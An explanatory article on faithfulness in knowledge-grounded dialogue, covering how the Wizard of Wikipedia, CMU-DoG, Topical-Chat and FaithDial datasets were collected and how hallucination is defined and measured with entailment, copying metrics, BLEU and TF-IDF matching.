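# Faithfulness in knowledge-grounded dialogue: how datasets are built and how hallucination is measured

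## What makes a knowledge-grounded reply faithful

A knowledge-grounded dialogue system receives a conversation and a piece of text, and must continue the conversation using that text. Researchers call the text the source or the knowledge, or a snippet if it is only a sentence or two long. A reply is faithful if the source supports everything the reply asserts, and any unsupported content is a hallucination. Papers also use "attributable", "grounded" and "entailed" with nearly the same meaning as "faithful". The task is a small, controlled version of what a chatbot does when it answers from search results or a company's manuals.

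Much of the research uses conversations typed by pairs of paid crowdworkers. One speaker, the Wizard, has the source, and the other, the Seeker, wants to learn about a topic. Researchers then train systems to take the Wizard's role.

An exchange from FaithDial, a dataset in which crowdworkers rewrote Wizard replies from an older collection, shows most of the difficulties in judging whether a reply is faithful. *FAITHDIAL* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) prints the old and new versions side by side. The Seeker would love to learn to surf, is terrified of sharks, and asks whether the Wizard surfs. The Wizard's one-sentence snippet defines surfing as a water sport in which the surfer rides on the "forward or deep face of a moving wave", which usually carries the surfer towards the shore. "I absolutely love to surf," the original Wizard answers, "just riding on the forward face of a moving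 wave is so exhilarating," and then asks whether there are a lot of sharks nearby.

This reply is good small talk that answers the question and uses some of the source's wording, but nothing in the snippet supports the claim that the Wizard surfs or loves surfing. Annotators labelled the reply a partial hallucination, meaning that the source supports only some of its content. They also labelled it a disclosure, a speech act that reveals opinions, feelings or experience, as opposed to edification, which states objective information. A crowdworker who surfs could write that sentence truthfully, but it would be false coming from a language model, which has never surfed.

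In the rewritten version, the Wizard says it can't surf, adds "I'm just your virtual bot!", and says it is sorry about the sharks. It also restates the definition of a surfer as a "did you know" question.

### The task, and how a model learns it

In the usual notation, the inputs are the history $\mathcal{H} = (u_1, \dots, u_{n-1})$, which lists the utterances so far, and the knowledge $\mathcal{K} = (k_1, \dots, k_j)$, which lists the facts or sentences in the source. The output is the next utterance, $u_n$. In the surfing exchange, $\mathcal{H}$ holds one utterance and $\mathcal{K}$ one sentence. In *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) say that $u_n$ should be coherent with $\mathcal{H}$ and supported by some non-empty part of $\mathcal{K}$. A reply can easily meet one condition without the other. They also point out that the last utterance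 in the history may be an open-ended remark rather than a question, which allows many more kinds of good reply than ordinary question answering does.

Real systems usually have to find the source before they can reply. Work on FaithDial skips this step. *CHARP* (Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues, 2024), for instance, assumes that the system already has the correct snippet, so a bad reply is caused by the model that wrote it and not by a search engine.

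To build such a system, researchers take a language model that has already learned from large amounts of general text and fine-tune it on the conversations. The model reads $\mathcal{K}$ and $\mathcal{H}$ joined into one input. The target is the gold reply, the one a human Wizard wrote. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ so as to make each word $w_t$ of the gold reply more probable given the words before it, which amounts to minimising

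$$-\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, \mathcal{H}, \mathcal{K}).$$

Training most of the FaithDial models took ten passes over the data in batches of 32, with at most the last three utterances as history. To produce a reply, the model draws one word at a time at random from the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities add up to 0.6.

The formula does not compare the gold reply with the source. If the gold reply is the original Wizard's, the loss falls when the model assigns a high probability to "love" after "I absolutely". In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) make the general point that these models learn to mimic the distribution of their training data, and that faithfulness is not necessarily part of the design. So if the human replies are unfaithful, imitation alone does not train the model to be more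 faithful.

### Supported by the source, or true in the world

Suppose the Wizard had replied that surfing made its Olympic debut at the Tokyo Games. The reply would be unfaithful because this fact, though true, is not in the snippet. Dziri, Milton and colleagues explicitly count unsupported content as hallucination even when it is true.

Now suppose someone swaps the snippet for one claiming that surfable waves occur only on lakes. A Wizard who repeats this claim is faithful to the snippet, even though the claim is false. FaithEval, a 2024 test by Ming and colleagues, includes contexts like this, which contradict common sense or world knowledge. According to *HalluLens* (2025), a review and benchmark of hallucination tests, language models have particular trouble with such contexts and often rely on what they learned in training instead.

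Not everyone agrees with the strict rule. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles and defined "factual hallucinations" as correct information that is missing from the article. In one example, an article about a candidate's selection for the London mayoral race doesn't give the year of the election, but a model's summary correctly gives it as 2016. They argued that such additions are acceptable if they improve the summary. A good sports report, for example, draws on the writer's knowledge of the game.

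However, their own data weakened the case for tolerating true additions. They separated intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the document, from extrinsic ones, which add material from outside it. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong, so very few would have been excused. The models with the most general pretraining had the highest share of correct additions, so the argument is probably stronger for current systems than for those of 2020.

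Research on dialogue mostly took the strict view. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) does not assess whether a statement is factual, and leaves the quality of the source to a separate evaluation. This makes annotation more practical, because annotators need only the source and the conversation and do not have to research the topic.

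Recent work keeps the distinction but uses the terms somewhat differently. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, separate "factuality hallucination", which conflicts with world knowledge or cannot be verified against it, from "faithfulness hallucination". The second term is broader than in dialogue research because it also covers text that ignores the user's instructions or contradicts what the model wrote earlier. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) turns the strict view into a paired test. The model gets the same question twice, once with a context that contains the key information and once with a context that lacks it. A faithful model answers in the first case and abstains in the second. A correct answer without the key information suggests that the model drew on its own memory.

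### The formal definition, and three replies that strain it

In the FaithDial paper, Dziri and colleagues define a reply $u_n$ as faithful with respect to $\mathcal{K}$ if and only if

$$\exists\, \Gamma_n \subseteq \mathcal{K}_n,\ \Gamma_n \neq \emptyset, \ \text{such that}\ \Gamma_n \models u_n.$$

The symbol $\models$ stands for semantic consequence. A reply is faithful when the source contains one or more facts that, if true, guarantee that the reply is true. Oddly, this means that when two documents in the source disagree, a reply that repeats either one counts as faithful.

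Natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither, serves as a practical approximation of $\models$. The surfing snippet entails "Surfers ride waves", contradicts "Surfing takes place on dry land", and neither entails nor contradicts "I love to surf". Only the entailed statement is faithful. Contradictions are easier to notice than errors of the third kind, which include the original Wizard's claim.

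People accept some statements as entailed that do not strictly follow. The FaithDial paper lists going from "She finished some of her work" to "She did not finish all of her work" as a legitimate way to reuse a source. Most listeners would draw that inference, but it is not logically valid, since someone who finished all of her work also finished some of it. Rashkin and colleagues define a statement $s$ as attributable to a source $P$ if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to $P$, $s$". In their example, the claim that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out is attributable to a paragraph that gives his date of birth and the month of release, though the hearer has to do some arithmetic. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over documents, likewise accepts both direct support and valid deductions from the sources.

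Even with this looser reading, some ordinary replies fit badly.

A greeting such as "Hello there!" asserts nothing, so it can never be false, and the definition, read literally, counts it as faithful. It seems more natural to conclude that the definition does not apply. Rashkin and colleagues require a reply to express a complete declarative statement before they test it, which excludes greetings. Annotation schemes for dialogue give greetings their own label. Rashkin and colleagues leave questions to future work, so their test does not cover the original Wizard's question about sharks. The rewritten Wizard's "did you know" question differs because it contains a claim that an annotator can check.

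A reply that repeats a fact from the history is harder to judge. If the Wizard replies "So you're afraid of sharks", it is repeating what the Seeker has just said, but the snippet doesn't mention sharks. The definition requires support from $\mathcal{K}$ and mentions $\mathcal{H}$ only as part of the setting. Consistent with this, the instructions to FaithDial's workers list "acknowledging information from the Seeker" as a type of unsupported content. Yet the rewritten gold reply acknowledges the Seeker's information when it sympathises about the sharks. A footnote explains that workers were to express empathy when a Seeker mentioned something very unfortunate.

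Rashkin and colleagues use the dialogue history only to interpret the reply. The annotator uses earlier turns to expand "He was 25 years old" into a full sentence about Harrison, then checks that sentence against the source. This works well for pronouns but less well for replies that reason from what the Seeker said. In an example from Ghaddar and colleagues, the Seeker has a sister who works as a baker in France and wonders where else she could work, and the snippet gives the number of bakeries in France and in Germany. The best reply suggests Germany, which requires using both the history and the snippet. When Ghaddar and colleagues ran FaithDial's hallucination classifier on human-written gold replies from their test set, it flagged 16% as hallucinated, compared with 0.4% of FaithDial's gold replies.

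FaithDial's Seekers are free to introduce facts of their own, so if the dialogue history counted as a source, a Wizard's reply could repeat a Seeker's mistake about surfing and still count as faithful. Counting the history as a source only for what Seekers say about themselves seems like a reasonable compromise, though neither definition includes it.

The reply "I'm just your virtual bot!" plainly fails the test when rewritten as "According to the snippet, I am a virtual bot", and so does the claim that the Wizard cannot surf. FaithDial accepts both, and describes an ideal Wizard as one that acknowledges being a bot and admits ignorance when the source does not hold the answer. An easy fix is to add to $\mathcal{K}$ the permanent fact that the speaker is a program without a body. This does little harm, since the fact is true of any system trained on the data, but it does extend the definition.

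Fallback replies such as "I don't know" have to be judged differently because they comment on the source rather than convey its content. Such a reply is appropriate only when the source lacks the answer and is misleading otherwise, so a judge has to consider the question as well. The paired test in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* is designed to do this.

### Faithful replies that are still bad

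A system could avoid hallucination by giving only generic replies, such as "Sounds good" or "That's nice", which convey no information and would fit almost any conversation. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues classify these replies separately from hallucinations because they consider a bland acknowledgement less harmful than a misleading claim. FaithDial's workers had to add information from the snippet to such replies.

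A system could also recite its source. If the Seeker asks "Do you surf?" and the Wizard responds with the dictionary definition of surfing, the source supports every word, but the reply is uncooperative because it doesn't answer the question. Reciting is the extreme case of an extractive reply, which copies the source's wording. An abstractive reply restates the meaning in new words. An extractive reply can still be cooperative, since a copied phrase may answer the question perfectly.

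To measure copying, dialogue researchers borrowed two formulas from work on news summaries by Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*. The procedure goes through the reply from left to right. At each word it looks for the longest run of words, starting there, that also appears in the source, marks the run as a copied fragment, and jumps past it. If there is no match, it moves on by one word. With $|S|$ for the number of words in the reply, $F$ for the set of fragments and $|f|$ for the length of a fragment,

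$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in F} |f|, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in F} |f|^2.$$

Coverage is the share of the reply's words that belong to a copied fragment. Density squares each fragment's length, so one long fragment counts for more than several short ones with the same total length.

The original Wizard's sentence about loving to surf has 18 words. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, its fragments are "to" (1 word), "on the forward" (3), "face of a moving wave" (5) and "is" (1). Coverage is $(1+3+5+1)/18 = 0.56$, and density is $(1+9+25+1)/18 = 2.0$. Three other replies to the same snippet give a sense of the scale:

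| Reply | Words | Fragment lengths | Coverage | Density | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Wizard's sentence | 18 | 1, 3, 5, 1 | 0.56 | 2.0 | No |
| "Waves usually push surfers towards land" | 6 | 1, 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Yes |
| "The wave rides on the surfer" | 6 | 2, 3, 1 | 1.0 | 2.33 | No |
| The whole snippet, recited | 36 | 36 | 1.0 | 36 | Yes |

The third reply gets the sport backwards using only words from the snippet. Grusky and colleagues added density to coverage with this problem in mind, because a writer can rearrange borrowed words to say something the source does not. Density separates the full recital from the other replies, but it still ranks the backwards reply above the accurate paraphrase.

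## How the first datasets were collected, 2018 to 2019

Researchers at Facebook released Wizard of Wikipedia in 2018. Carnegie Mellon University's CMU-DoG appeared in the same year and Amazon's Topical-Chat in 2019, and the three became the standard English datasets for knowledge-grounded dialogue. The Wizard who loved to surf, from Wizard of Wikipedia, was a paid worker whose instructions did not require every statement to come from the source.

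The first datasets were built mainly to make chatbots less dull. Chatbots of the time learned to map one utterance to the next, and their replies were often bland or repetitive. Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Wizard of Wikipedia* that such models "generate and hope", meaning that they rely on whatever training left in their weights and look nothing up. In a chat with a user, one of their comparison models, which had no access to Wikipedia, listed the ingredients of cookies as "flour, oil, oil, and oil".

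To learn to use a text in conversation, a model needs examples of people doing so, with a record of which text they used. Some earlier projects had attached outside text, such as Foursquare tips about local businesses, to conversations whose writers had not worked from it, so nobody could tell from the data when the text was useful.

Researchers also held chat to a different standard from question answering. In *A Survey of Document Grounded Dialogue Systems (DGDS)*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019) wrote that research on answering questions about a document focuses more on accuracy, while research on chatting about one focuses more on fluency, informativeness and coherence. If the document lacks the answer, a question-answering system typically outputs a fixed "CANNOTANSWER", while a chat partner may admit ignorance, ask a question or change the subject. Ma and colleagues expected both speakers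 to offer "a mixture of facts and personal feelings", and the surfing Wizard met that standard well.

### Wizard of Wikipedia: one clicked sentence

Each conversation started with a choice of two or three related topics. Dinan and colleagues took their topics from Persona-Chat, an older dataset for which crowdworkers had written short first-person profiles. Annotators matched lines from the profiles to Wikipedia pages. For example, they matched "Ariel is my favorite princess" to the page on *The Little Mermaid*. The final 1,365 topics include commuting, Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger. Because the topics came from statements about what people like, own or do, they probably encouraged workers to talk about themselves.

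One worker played the Apprentice (this dataset's name for the Seeker), a curious learner who wants to go into depth while keeping the chat fun. The other played the Wizard, whose instructions described meeting someone who "seems quite curious" and being "eager to discuss a topic with them". Dinan and colleagues told Wizards not to simply parrot the source, and to present knowledge in a fun and engaging way if possible.

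Each time the Apprentice sent a message, the Wizard went through the same steps:

1. A search engine looked up the last two turns and showed the first paragraph of the seven best-matching articles for them, together with the first ten sentences of the article on the topic. This came to about 61 candidate sentences per turn.
2. The Wizard clicked on an article's title to open it, then clicked on the sentence most relevant to the reply they wanted to make. If nothing seemed relevant, they chose "no sentence used".
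3. The Wizard typed a reply.

The Apprentice saw none of the articles. Before each chat, the software randomly set a minimum of four or five turns per worker, and either worker could end the chat once both had reached it. The workers produced 22,311 conversations with 201,999 utterances, about nine per conversation.

The click was an advance because it came from the Wizard, the person writing the reply. ParlAI, the software project that distributes the data, calls the clicked sentence the "gold knowledge" on its *Wizard of Wikipedia* page. But a click shows only that the Wizard found the sentence relevant, not how much of the reply is based on it.

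Two of the conversations that Dinan and colleagues print include replies that go beyond the Wikipedia sentence they are based on. In one, the Apprentice is a lifeguard and asks how the Wizard knows so much about the job. The Wizard answers that they have "just been around beaches" and aren't a very strong swimmer. No sentence in Wikipedia could support this, because the question was about the Wizard.

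In the other, less obvious case, an Apprentice asks whether armadillos are native to a Spanish-speaking part of the world, and the Wizard says they are "most commonly found in North, Central, and South America". The retrieved text gives this range for one species, the nine-banded armadillo, while another sentence describes armadillos in general as New World mammals. Someone who had read both sentences would find the answer reasonable, but a checker who had only the first would have to call it an overgeneralisation. The Wizard could read dozens of sentences but select only one, so some replies look less faithful in the data than they were to the text the Wizard saw.

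Wizards chose "no sentence used" only 6.2% of the time, but a later audit found unsupported content in more than 60% of the replies. Most of this content must therefore be in replies for which the wizard did click a sentence, like the surfing reply. Cleaning the data by dropping the turns without a sentence would remove very little of the unsupported content.

The Apprentices' behaviour also made it difficult for Wizards to give only information. Apprentices asked a question in only 13.9% of their utterances. In 49.3%, they made a new or follow-on statement without asking or answering a question. A Wizard who has just read "I especially like Gelato" has no question to look up, and would naturally reply by mentioning an ice cream they like.

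### Success as being liked

Dinan and colleagues then trained models to play the Wizard and tested them in live conversations with workers. After three to five turns, the worker rated how much they "liked" the conversation on a scale of 1 to 5, which the researchers called the engagingness rating. As a rough measure of knowledge, they also computed the word overlap between the model's side of the chat and the first ten sentences of the topic's Wikipedia page. They measured this overlap with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that appear in those sentences and the share of the sentences' words that the model used.

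They compared two kinds of model. A retrieval model picks its reply from the utterances in the training data, so a human wrote every line it produces. A generative model writes a new reply word by word. For topics that also appear in the training data, the results were:

| Conversation partner | Rating | Overlap with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Another person, without Wikipedia on screen | 4.13 | 11.1 |
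| Retrieval model with knowledge | 3.43 | 23.4 |
| Retrieval model without knowledge | 3.33 | 19.8 |
| Generative model with knowledge | 2.92 | 30.0 |
| Generative model without knowledge | 2.11 | 15.3 |

Workers rated the generative model clearly higher when it had access to knowledge, but the difference for the retrieval model was not statistically significant. The generative model with knowledge had the highest overlap with Wikipedia of anything in the table, yet workers rated it lower than either retrieval model.

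The retrieval models sometimes replied with personal claims that other people had written. In a conversation about e-books, one model said it had a Kindle, and in its next message said it had once had a Nook. Dinan and colleagues starred the "clear factual mistakes" in some of the conversations they printed. They starred a model's advice to visit Crete, which it gave to someone asking about Ireland, but not the line "I like rib eye" in a different conversation. They seem to have counted only errors about the world as mistakes and accepted a model's invented tastes as ordinary conversation.

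They were concerned that a model could display knowledge by copying Wikipedia and still "not be engaging at all", as they put it in a footnote. To catch this, they measured both knowledge and engagement and wanted both to be high. Neither measure compares a reply with the sentence it is supposed to be based on.

### CMU-DoG: a film in four parts

In *A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations*, Zhou, Prabhumoye and Black (2018) wanted systems that could move smoothly between giving information and casual chat. They expected their method to carry over to manuals and instruction booklets, but used films because workers stayed on the subject when discussing them. They also let workers choose from several films to get them invested in the task.

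The dataset covers 30 films. For each film, the researchers prepared a four-section document from its Wikipedia article. The first section gives the year, director, genre, cast, review scores, some critics' comments and a short introduction. The other three each describe one key scene in a paragraph averaging 143 words.

Workers saw the first section when they entered the chatroom. The second section appeared after six turns, and another followed every three turns after that. A turn here is a handover from one speaker to the other. Each conversation had to last at least 12 turns, and the 4,112 conversations average about 21.

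There were two scenarios:

- In 2,128 conversations, only one worker had the document. That worker had to name the film and try to persuade the other to watch it, or not to watch it, using the information in the document. The other worker had to pretend to be interested and gather enough information to decide.
- In 1,984 conversations, both workers had the document. They had to imagine that they had just watched the film, discuss the document, and show whether they liked or disliked the film.

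In both scenarios, everyone who held a document also received this rule: "You cannot use information you personally know that is not included there." CMU-DoG is the only one of the three datasets with an explicit ban on using outside knowledge.

In the second scenario, the ban is hard to reconcile with the instruction to show likes and dislikes, because the document does not contain the worker's opinion of the film and the worker has to add it. Perhaps Zhou and colleagues meant "information" to cover facts and not feelings. Even so, they instructed workers to write a lot that the document cannot support.

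Some workers had no real opinion of the film and gave one as part of their role. Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, has a Hindi–English version of part of the data called *cmu hinglish dog*. It includes a chat about *The Social Network* in which both workers had the document. One of them calls it "a surprisingly good movie" and praises the acting of Justin Timberlake and Jesse Eisenberg. In the survey at the end of the task, the same worker reported never having seen the film, according to Hugging Face's list of answer codes.

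The rule had some effect. In a conversation about *Batman Begins* from the same file, the worker without the document asks how long the film is, and the worker with it apologises for not being sure "based on the given document". In a conversation about *Inception* that Zhou and colleagues print, the document holder answers the same question with "Doesn't say how long it is", and later gives similar replies about awards and box-office takings. Both document holders also depart from the document elsewhere. One opens with "It is a great movie!", and the other mentions having loved the Dark Knight films. These few conversations can't show how often workers followed the rule, but they show that the same worker could follow it when asked for facts and still express feelings that didn't come from the document.

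The *Inception* document lists the film's year as 2009, and the worker repeats this date. The reply is faithful to the document but false, because the film came out in 2010.

### Grading conversations by shared words

Zhou and colleagues used BLEU, a score from machine translation research, to check automatically whether conversations stayed close to their documents. In its usual form, BLEU calculates what share of the one-word sequences in a text also occur in a reference text, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the text is shorter than the reference. Here the text was everything that both workers wrote, and the reference was the film's document.

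The score determined a rating for the whole conversation:

| Rating | Condition | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low quality | BLEU of 0.1 or less | 1,443 |
| 2 | Everything else | 2,142 |
| 3 | BLEU above 0.587 and more than 12 turns | 527 |

The upper threshold is the mean score of the conversations outside the lowest group (0.385) plus one standard deviation (0.202).

A conversation rates highly on this measure if it uses many of the document's words in the same order. Like coverage and density, the measure can favour a distortion that reuses the document's words over an accurate paraphrase. It is also calculated over the whole conversation, so a high rating can't be used to judge any single reply. In their own experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained and tested their models on all of the conversations, including those they considered low quality.

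Workers with the document averaged a BLEU score of 0.22, and workers without it averaged 0.03. Zhou and colleagues also took these scores to suggest that workers had not made much use of outside knowledge about the films. This doesn't follow, because one would expect low overlap from outside knowledge as well as from opinions and small talk, and BLEU doesn't distinguish between them.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how many words the chat shared with the document. For each utterance in the first scenario, they counted the words that also appear in the current section, leaving out common function words and anything from the previous three utterances. The average was 0.78 words, in utterances that averaged almost 13. In the second scenario they counted over the whole stretch of chat for a section, and found 5.84 new words in about 117. They present these numbers as evidence that workers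 used the document. The workers evidently did, but most of what they typed was not taken word for word from it, though some of it will have been paraphrase.

The data does not reliably record which text a reply used. Each utterance is labeled with the number of the section that was current at the time, but new sections appeared beneath the earlier ones, and workers went on using those. In the *Inception* chat, the holder names the director and the year while the second section is current. Both facts come from the first section, and the second describes a plot set on a ten-hour flight. A checker who compares the reply with its recorded section would mark it as unsupported, although the worker was reading from the document. The mismatch also affects training. The model that Zhou and colleagues built received the current section and the previous utterance, so this example trained it to produce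 "Christopher Nolan" from text that does not mention him.

They judged the resulting model on engagement and fluency, but did not check its replies against the documents. Workers who compared single replies preferred the model with the document 43.9% of the time and a model without it 36.4% of the time, and otherwise had no preference. On a four-point readability scale, the model with the document scored 3.84 and the one without it scored 2.88. These results were good evidence that documents help a model to chat.

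### Topical-Chat: two readers and no fixed roles

Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues first presented the Topical-Chat dataset at a speech conference in 2019 and describe it in *Topical-Chat* (2023). They built it for the Alexa Prize, a contest in which university teams create chatbots for social conversation. According to Ma and colleagues, the contest asked for bots that could hold a coherent and engaging conversation for at least 20 minutes. Amazon's announcement of the release, *Topical Chat dataset helps researchers address hard challenges in natural conversation*, lists among the research aims how people move between topics and the "integration of fact and opinion into dialogue", so Amazon wanted to collect personal opinion as well as fact.

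The designers thought that fixed teacher and learner roles were unlike real conversation, where each person knows some things that the other doesn't. So they gave both workers something to read. They started with 300 people, places and other subjects that users had mentioned to earlier Alexa Prize bots. For each, they gathered the opening of its Wikipedia article and eight to ten "fun facts" from the Reddit forum r/todayilearned. They also collected 3,088 *Washington Post* articles from 2018 that each mentioned at least three of the subjects.

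A pair of workers received reading sets about three subjects from one article, in one of four configurations:

| Configuration | Article | Wikipedia text | Fun facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both workers | Same | Different |
| B | Both workers | Short version for one, longer summary for the other | Same |
| C | Neither worker | Same | Same |
| D | Both workers | Same | Same |

The different reading sets gave each worker something to teach the other, but they also make faithfulness harder to judge. In a printed conversation from configuration A, one worker reports that the Earth will run out of helium by the end of the century, and the partner replies, "No more birthday balloons huh?" The reply makes sense as a response to the first worker's message, but the partner's own reading set does not support it if the helium fact was missing from that set.

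Workers needed at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99% to take part. Their task was to have a natural, coherent and engaging conversation grounded in the reading sets, which stayed on the screen. The software accepted a conversation only after 20 turns. While waiting for a reply, each worker labelled the sentiment of their own message, rated the partner's previous message from "Poor" to "Excellent", and marked where their own message had come from. The possible sources were the three factual sections, the four parts of the article, and "Personal Knowledge", and a worker could mark more than one.

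So workers here could use personal knowledge, which CMU-DoG prohibited, and report it as a source on a form. The label is potentially very useful because the worker knows best where a message came from. But it covers the whole message, and an article label identifies only a section, which may contain many sentences. A message labeled "Article Section 1" and "Personal Knowledge" could come mostly from either source.

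Gopalakrishnan and colleagues reviewed some conversations by hand and rejected those that fell below thresholds on automated quality metrics. They paid bonuses for exceptionally good conversations. They do not define the metrics or mention checking messages against the reading sets. According to Hugging Face's *Topical-Chat* page, the released data contains 10,784 conversations and 235,281 utterances, an average of nearly 22 per conversation.

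### Finding the source after the reply

To train a model on this data, the researchers needed to give it a short piece of text for each reply, and the workers had not picked one. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues filled the gap with a computation. They took the human reply $x$, compared it with every sentence $k_i$ in that worker's reading set, and kept the most similar one:

$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_{k_i} \frac{x \cdot k_i}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert k_i \rVert}.$$

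Here $x$ and $k_i$ are TF-IDF vectors, which are lists of word weights. A word's weight rises with the number of times it appears in the sentence and falls with the number of sentences in the collection that contain it, so a rare word such as "pink" counts for more than a common one such as "room". The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if the sentences have the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none.

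Hedayatnia, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Policy-Driven Neural Response Generation for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Systems*, applied a similar method to the whole dataset, for both complete turns and their individual sentences. They linked a reply to its best match only if the similarity was above 0.2, a threshold they set by hand, and treated the results as ground truth. Automatic labelling saved them the time and cost of human annotation.

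A small invented example shows what such a label can and can't establish. Take a reading set with two sentences, "Iowa gives visiting teams a pink locker room" and "The team plays football in Iowa City". To keep the arithmetic simple, let "Iowa", "Ohio", "pink" and "locker" have weight 2, other content words weight 1, and function words (including "has" and "no") weight 0. For the reply "Iowa has a pink locker room", the shared words contribute $4+4+4+1 = 13$. The reply's vector has length $\sqrt{13}$ and the first sentence's has length $\sqrt{16}$, so the similarity is $13/(3.61 \times 4) = 0.90$. The second sentence scores only 0.39, so the first becomes the label. Other replies give:

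| Reply | Similarity to the first sentence | Linked to it? | Supported by it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Iowa has a pink locker room" | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
| "Iowa has no pink locker room" | 0.90 | Yes | No |
| "My school in Ohio had a pink locker room" | 0.60 | Yes | No |
| "Guests there get changed somewhere rosy" | 0 | No | Yes |

The method can't distinguish a statement from its denial, because both use the same content words. It also links a personal memory to a fact about somewhere else and misses an accurate paraphrase. These failures are inherent in word matching, though real TF-IDF weights would change the exact scores.

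A deeper problem is that the search starts from the finished reply and picks the sentence that most resembles it, so it finds a best match unless every score is zero. Even a reply that a worker wrote entirely from memory would get a match, and on a shared topic that match could easily score above 0.2. The label can suggest which sentence the worker used if they used one, but it can't be evidence that they used any.

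The documentation for the relabelled data, Hugging Face's *Enriched Topical-Chat*, includes an apparently real example. A message asks whether the partner knew that the University of Iowa's locker room is pink, then adds, "I wonder why?" The first sentence matches a Wikipedia sentence with a score of 0.73. The second has a score of 0.0, meaning it shares no weighted words with anything in the reading set, yet it is still assigned a "ground truth" source, 100 characters from the start of a section of the newspaper article. The best match for the whole message comes from the list of fun facts, with a score of 0.67. The release includes the scores, so users can discard the zero-score match, but anyone who reads only the label would take the second sentence to be grounded.

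Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also collected some human evidence on how well the labels fit. For 150 points in different conversations, they showed annotators the selected sentence and several possible replies, and asked how effectively each reply used the sentence, on a scale of 0 to 3. The human replies averaged 1.92. The models that had received the sentence averaged 0.63 and 0.80, and those without it 0.08 and 0.12. The human average was far from the maximum even though the method had picked each sentence for its similarity to the human reply. This was the closest that any of the three projects came to measuring faithfulness, but a reply could score 3 by using the sentence well and still add something false.

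The labels also give models an advantage in training that they lose in live conversation. In training, the model receives a sentence that the computer chose using the correct answer. A live conversation has no correct answer, and Gopalakrishnan and colleagues call choosing a sentence without one an open problem. Hedayatnia and colleagues searched with the partner's last message instead, which may turn up a different sentence.

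### Rules, incentives and the three protocols

In their 2022 audit, Dziri and colleagues attributed hallucination in the datasets partly to workers' "loose incentive" to stay with the source. Workers could ignore it, use what they knew, or take on a fictional persona. This describes Wizard of Wikipedia and Topical-Chat well. Workers produced the lively conversation the designers asked for, and they had no reason to leave out a true and interesting remark because it was not in the source.

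This explanation fits CMU-DoG less well, because its workers had a clear rule, yet the audit found unsupported content in most of its replies too. This may be because the rule was not enforced and conflicted with a request for opinions. The audit may also have counted some replies as unsupported when they drew on a different section of the document. The comparison can't show how much each factor mattered, because the datasets also differ in subject, roles and source length. It does suggest that a written ban has little effect when the rest of the task encourages what the ban forbids.

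The length of the source may also matter. According to Dziri and colleagues, it averages 27 words in Wizard of Wikipedia, 215 in CMU-DoG and 300 in Topical-Chat. When they later chose a dataset to rewrite for FaithDial, they preferred Wizard of Wikipedia partly for its short snippets, reasoning that people have trouble navigating longer texts and hallucinate more. However, the 27-word average is for the sentence the Wizard clicked, and the Wizards had a much longer set of articles to search.

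| | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 22,311 | 4,112 | 10,784 |
| Roles | Wizard and Apprentice | Persuader and possible viewer, or two people who have "just watched" the film | No fixed roles |
| Who sees the source | Wizard only | One worker or both | Both, with identical or partly different texts |
| Average source length | 27 words | 215 words | 300 words |
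| Rule on personal knowledge | No ban | Banned for everyone with a document | Permitted, with its own label |
| Record of grounding | Sentence the Wizard clicked, or "no sentence used" | Section on display at the time | Section or "Personal Knowledge", marked by the worker; later, a sentence matched by TF-IDF |
| Checks on the conversations | Apprentice's rating of the Wizard | Word overlap with the document (BLEU) | Partner ratings, manual review and automated metrics |
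| Human tests of the models | How much people liked the chat | Engagement and fluency | Comprehensibility, relevance, interest and use of the selected sentence |

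## Training faithful models on unfaithful data, 2020 to 2021

The first response to hallucination was to keep the datasets and change the training or the model, though some researchers doubted that the data was clean. In *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021) found first-person language in 44% of the 73,571 Wizard replies that they took from Wizard of Wikipedia for training. An NLI model judged that only 23% of the replies were entailed by the sentence the Wizard had clicked. But they thought that collecting new data under stricter rules would be expensive and perhaps difficult, so they looked for a way to train on the existing data.

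The models in this work are tiny by 2026 standards, and their scores don't indicate how well current systems perform.

### Control tokens

Rashkin and colleagues labelled every training reply by how closely it kept to its source. They put these labels at the start of the model's input as control tokens, extra symbols that describe the reply to come. The technique came from CTRL, a 2019 language model, and later papers also call the dialogue version CTRL.

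Before training, a program scores each gold reply on three measures:

- **Objective voice.** The program checks the reply against a list of first-person singular pronouns, such as "I" and "my".
- **Lexical precision.** This is the share of the reply's words that appear anywhere in the source, which makes it almost the same as coverage. The program sorts the training replies into high, medium and low thirds.
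- **Entailment.** An NLI model decides whether the source entails the reply. "Contradicts" and "neither" both count as not entailed.

The original Wizard's reply about surfing, including its question about sharks, contains "I", so it gets the token for first person. Of its 26 words, 12 appear in the snippet, giving a precision of 0.46. The training average is 0.43, so the reply probably belongs to the middle third. The snippet does not entail the reply. The model therefore trains on this reply with tokens that mean "first person", "medium precision" and "not entailed".

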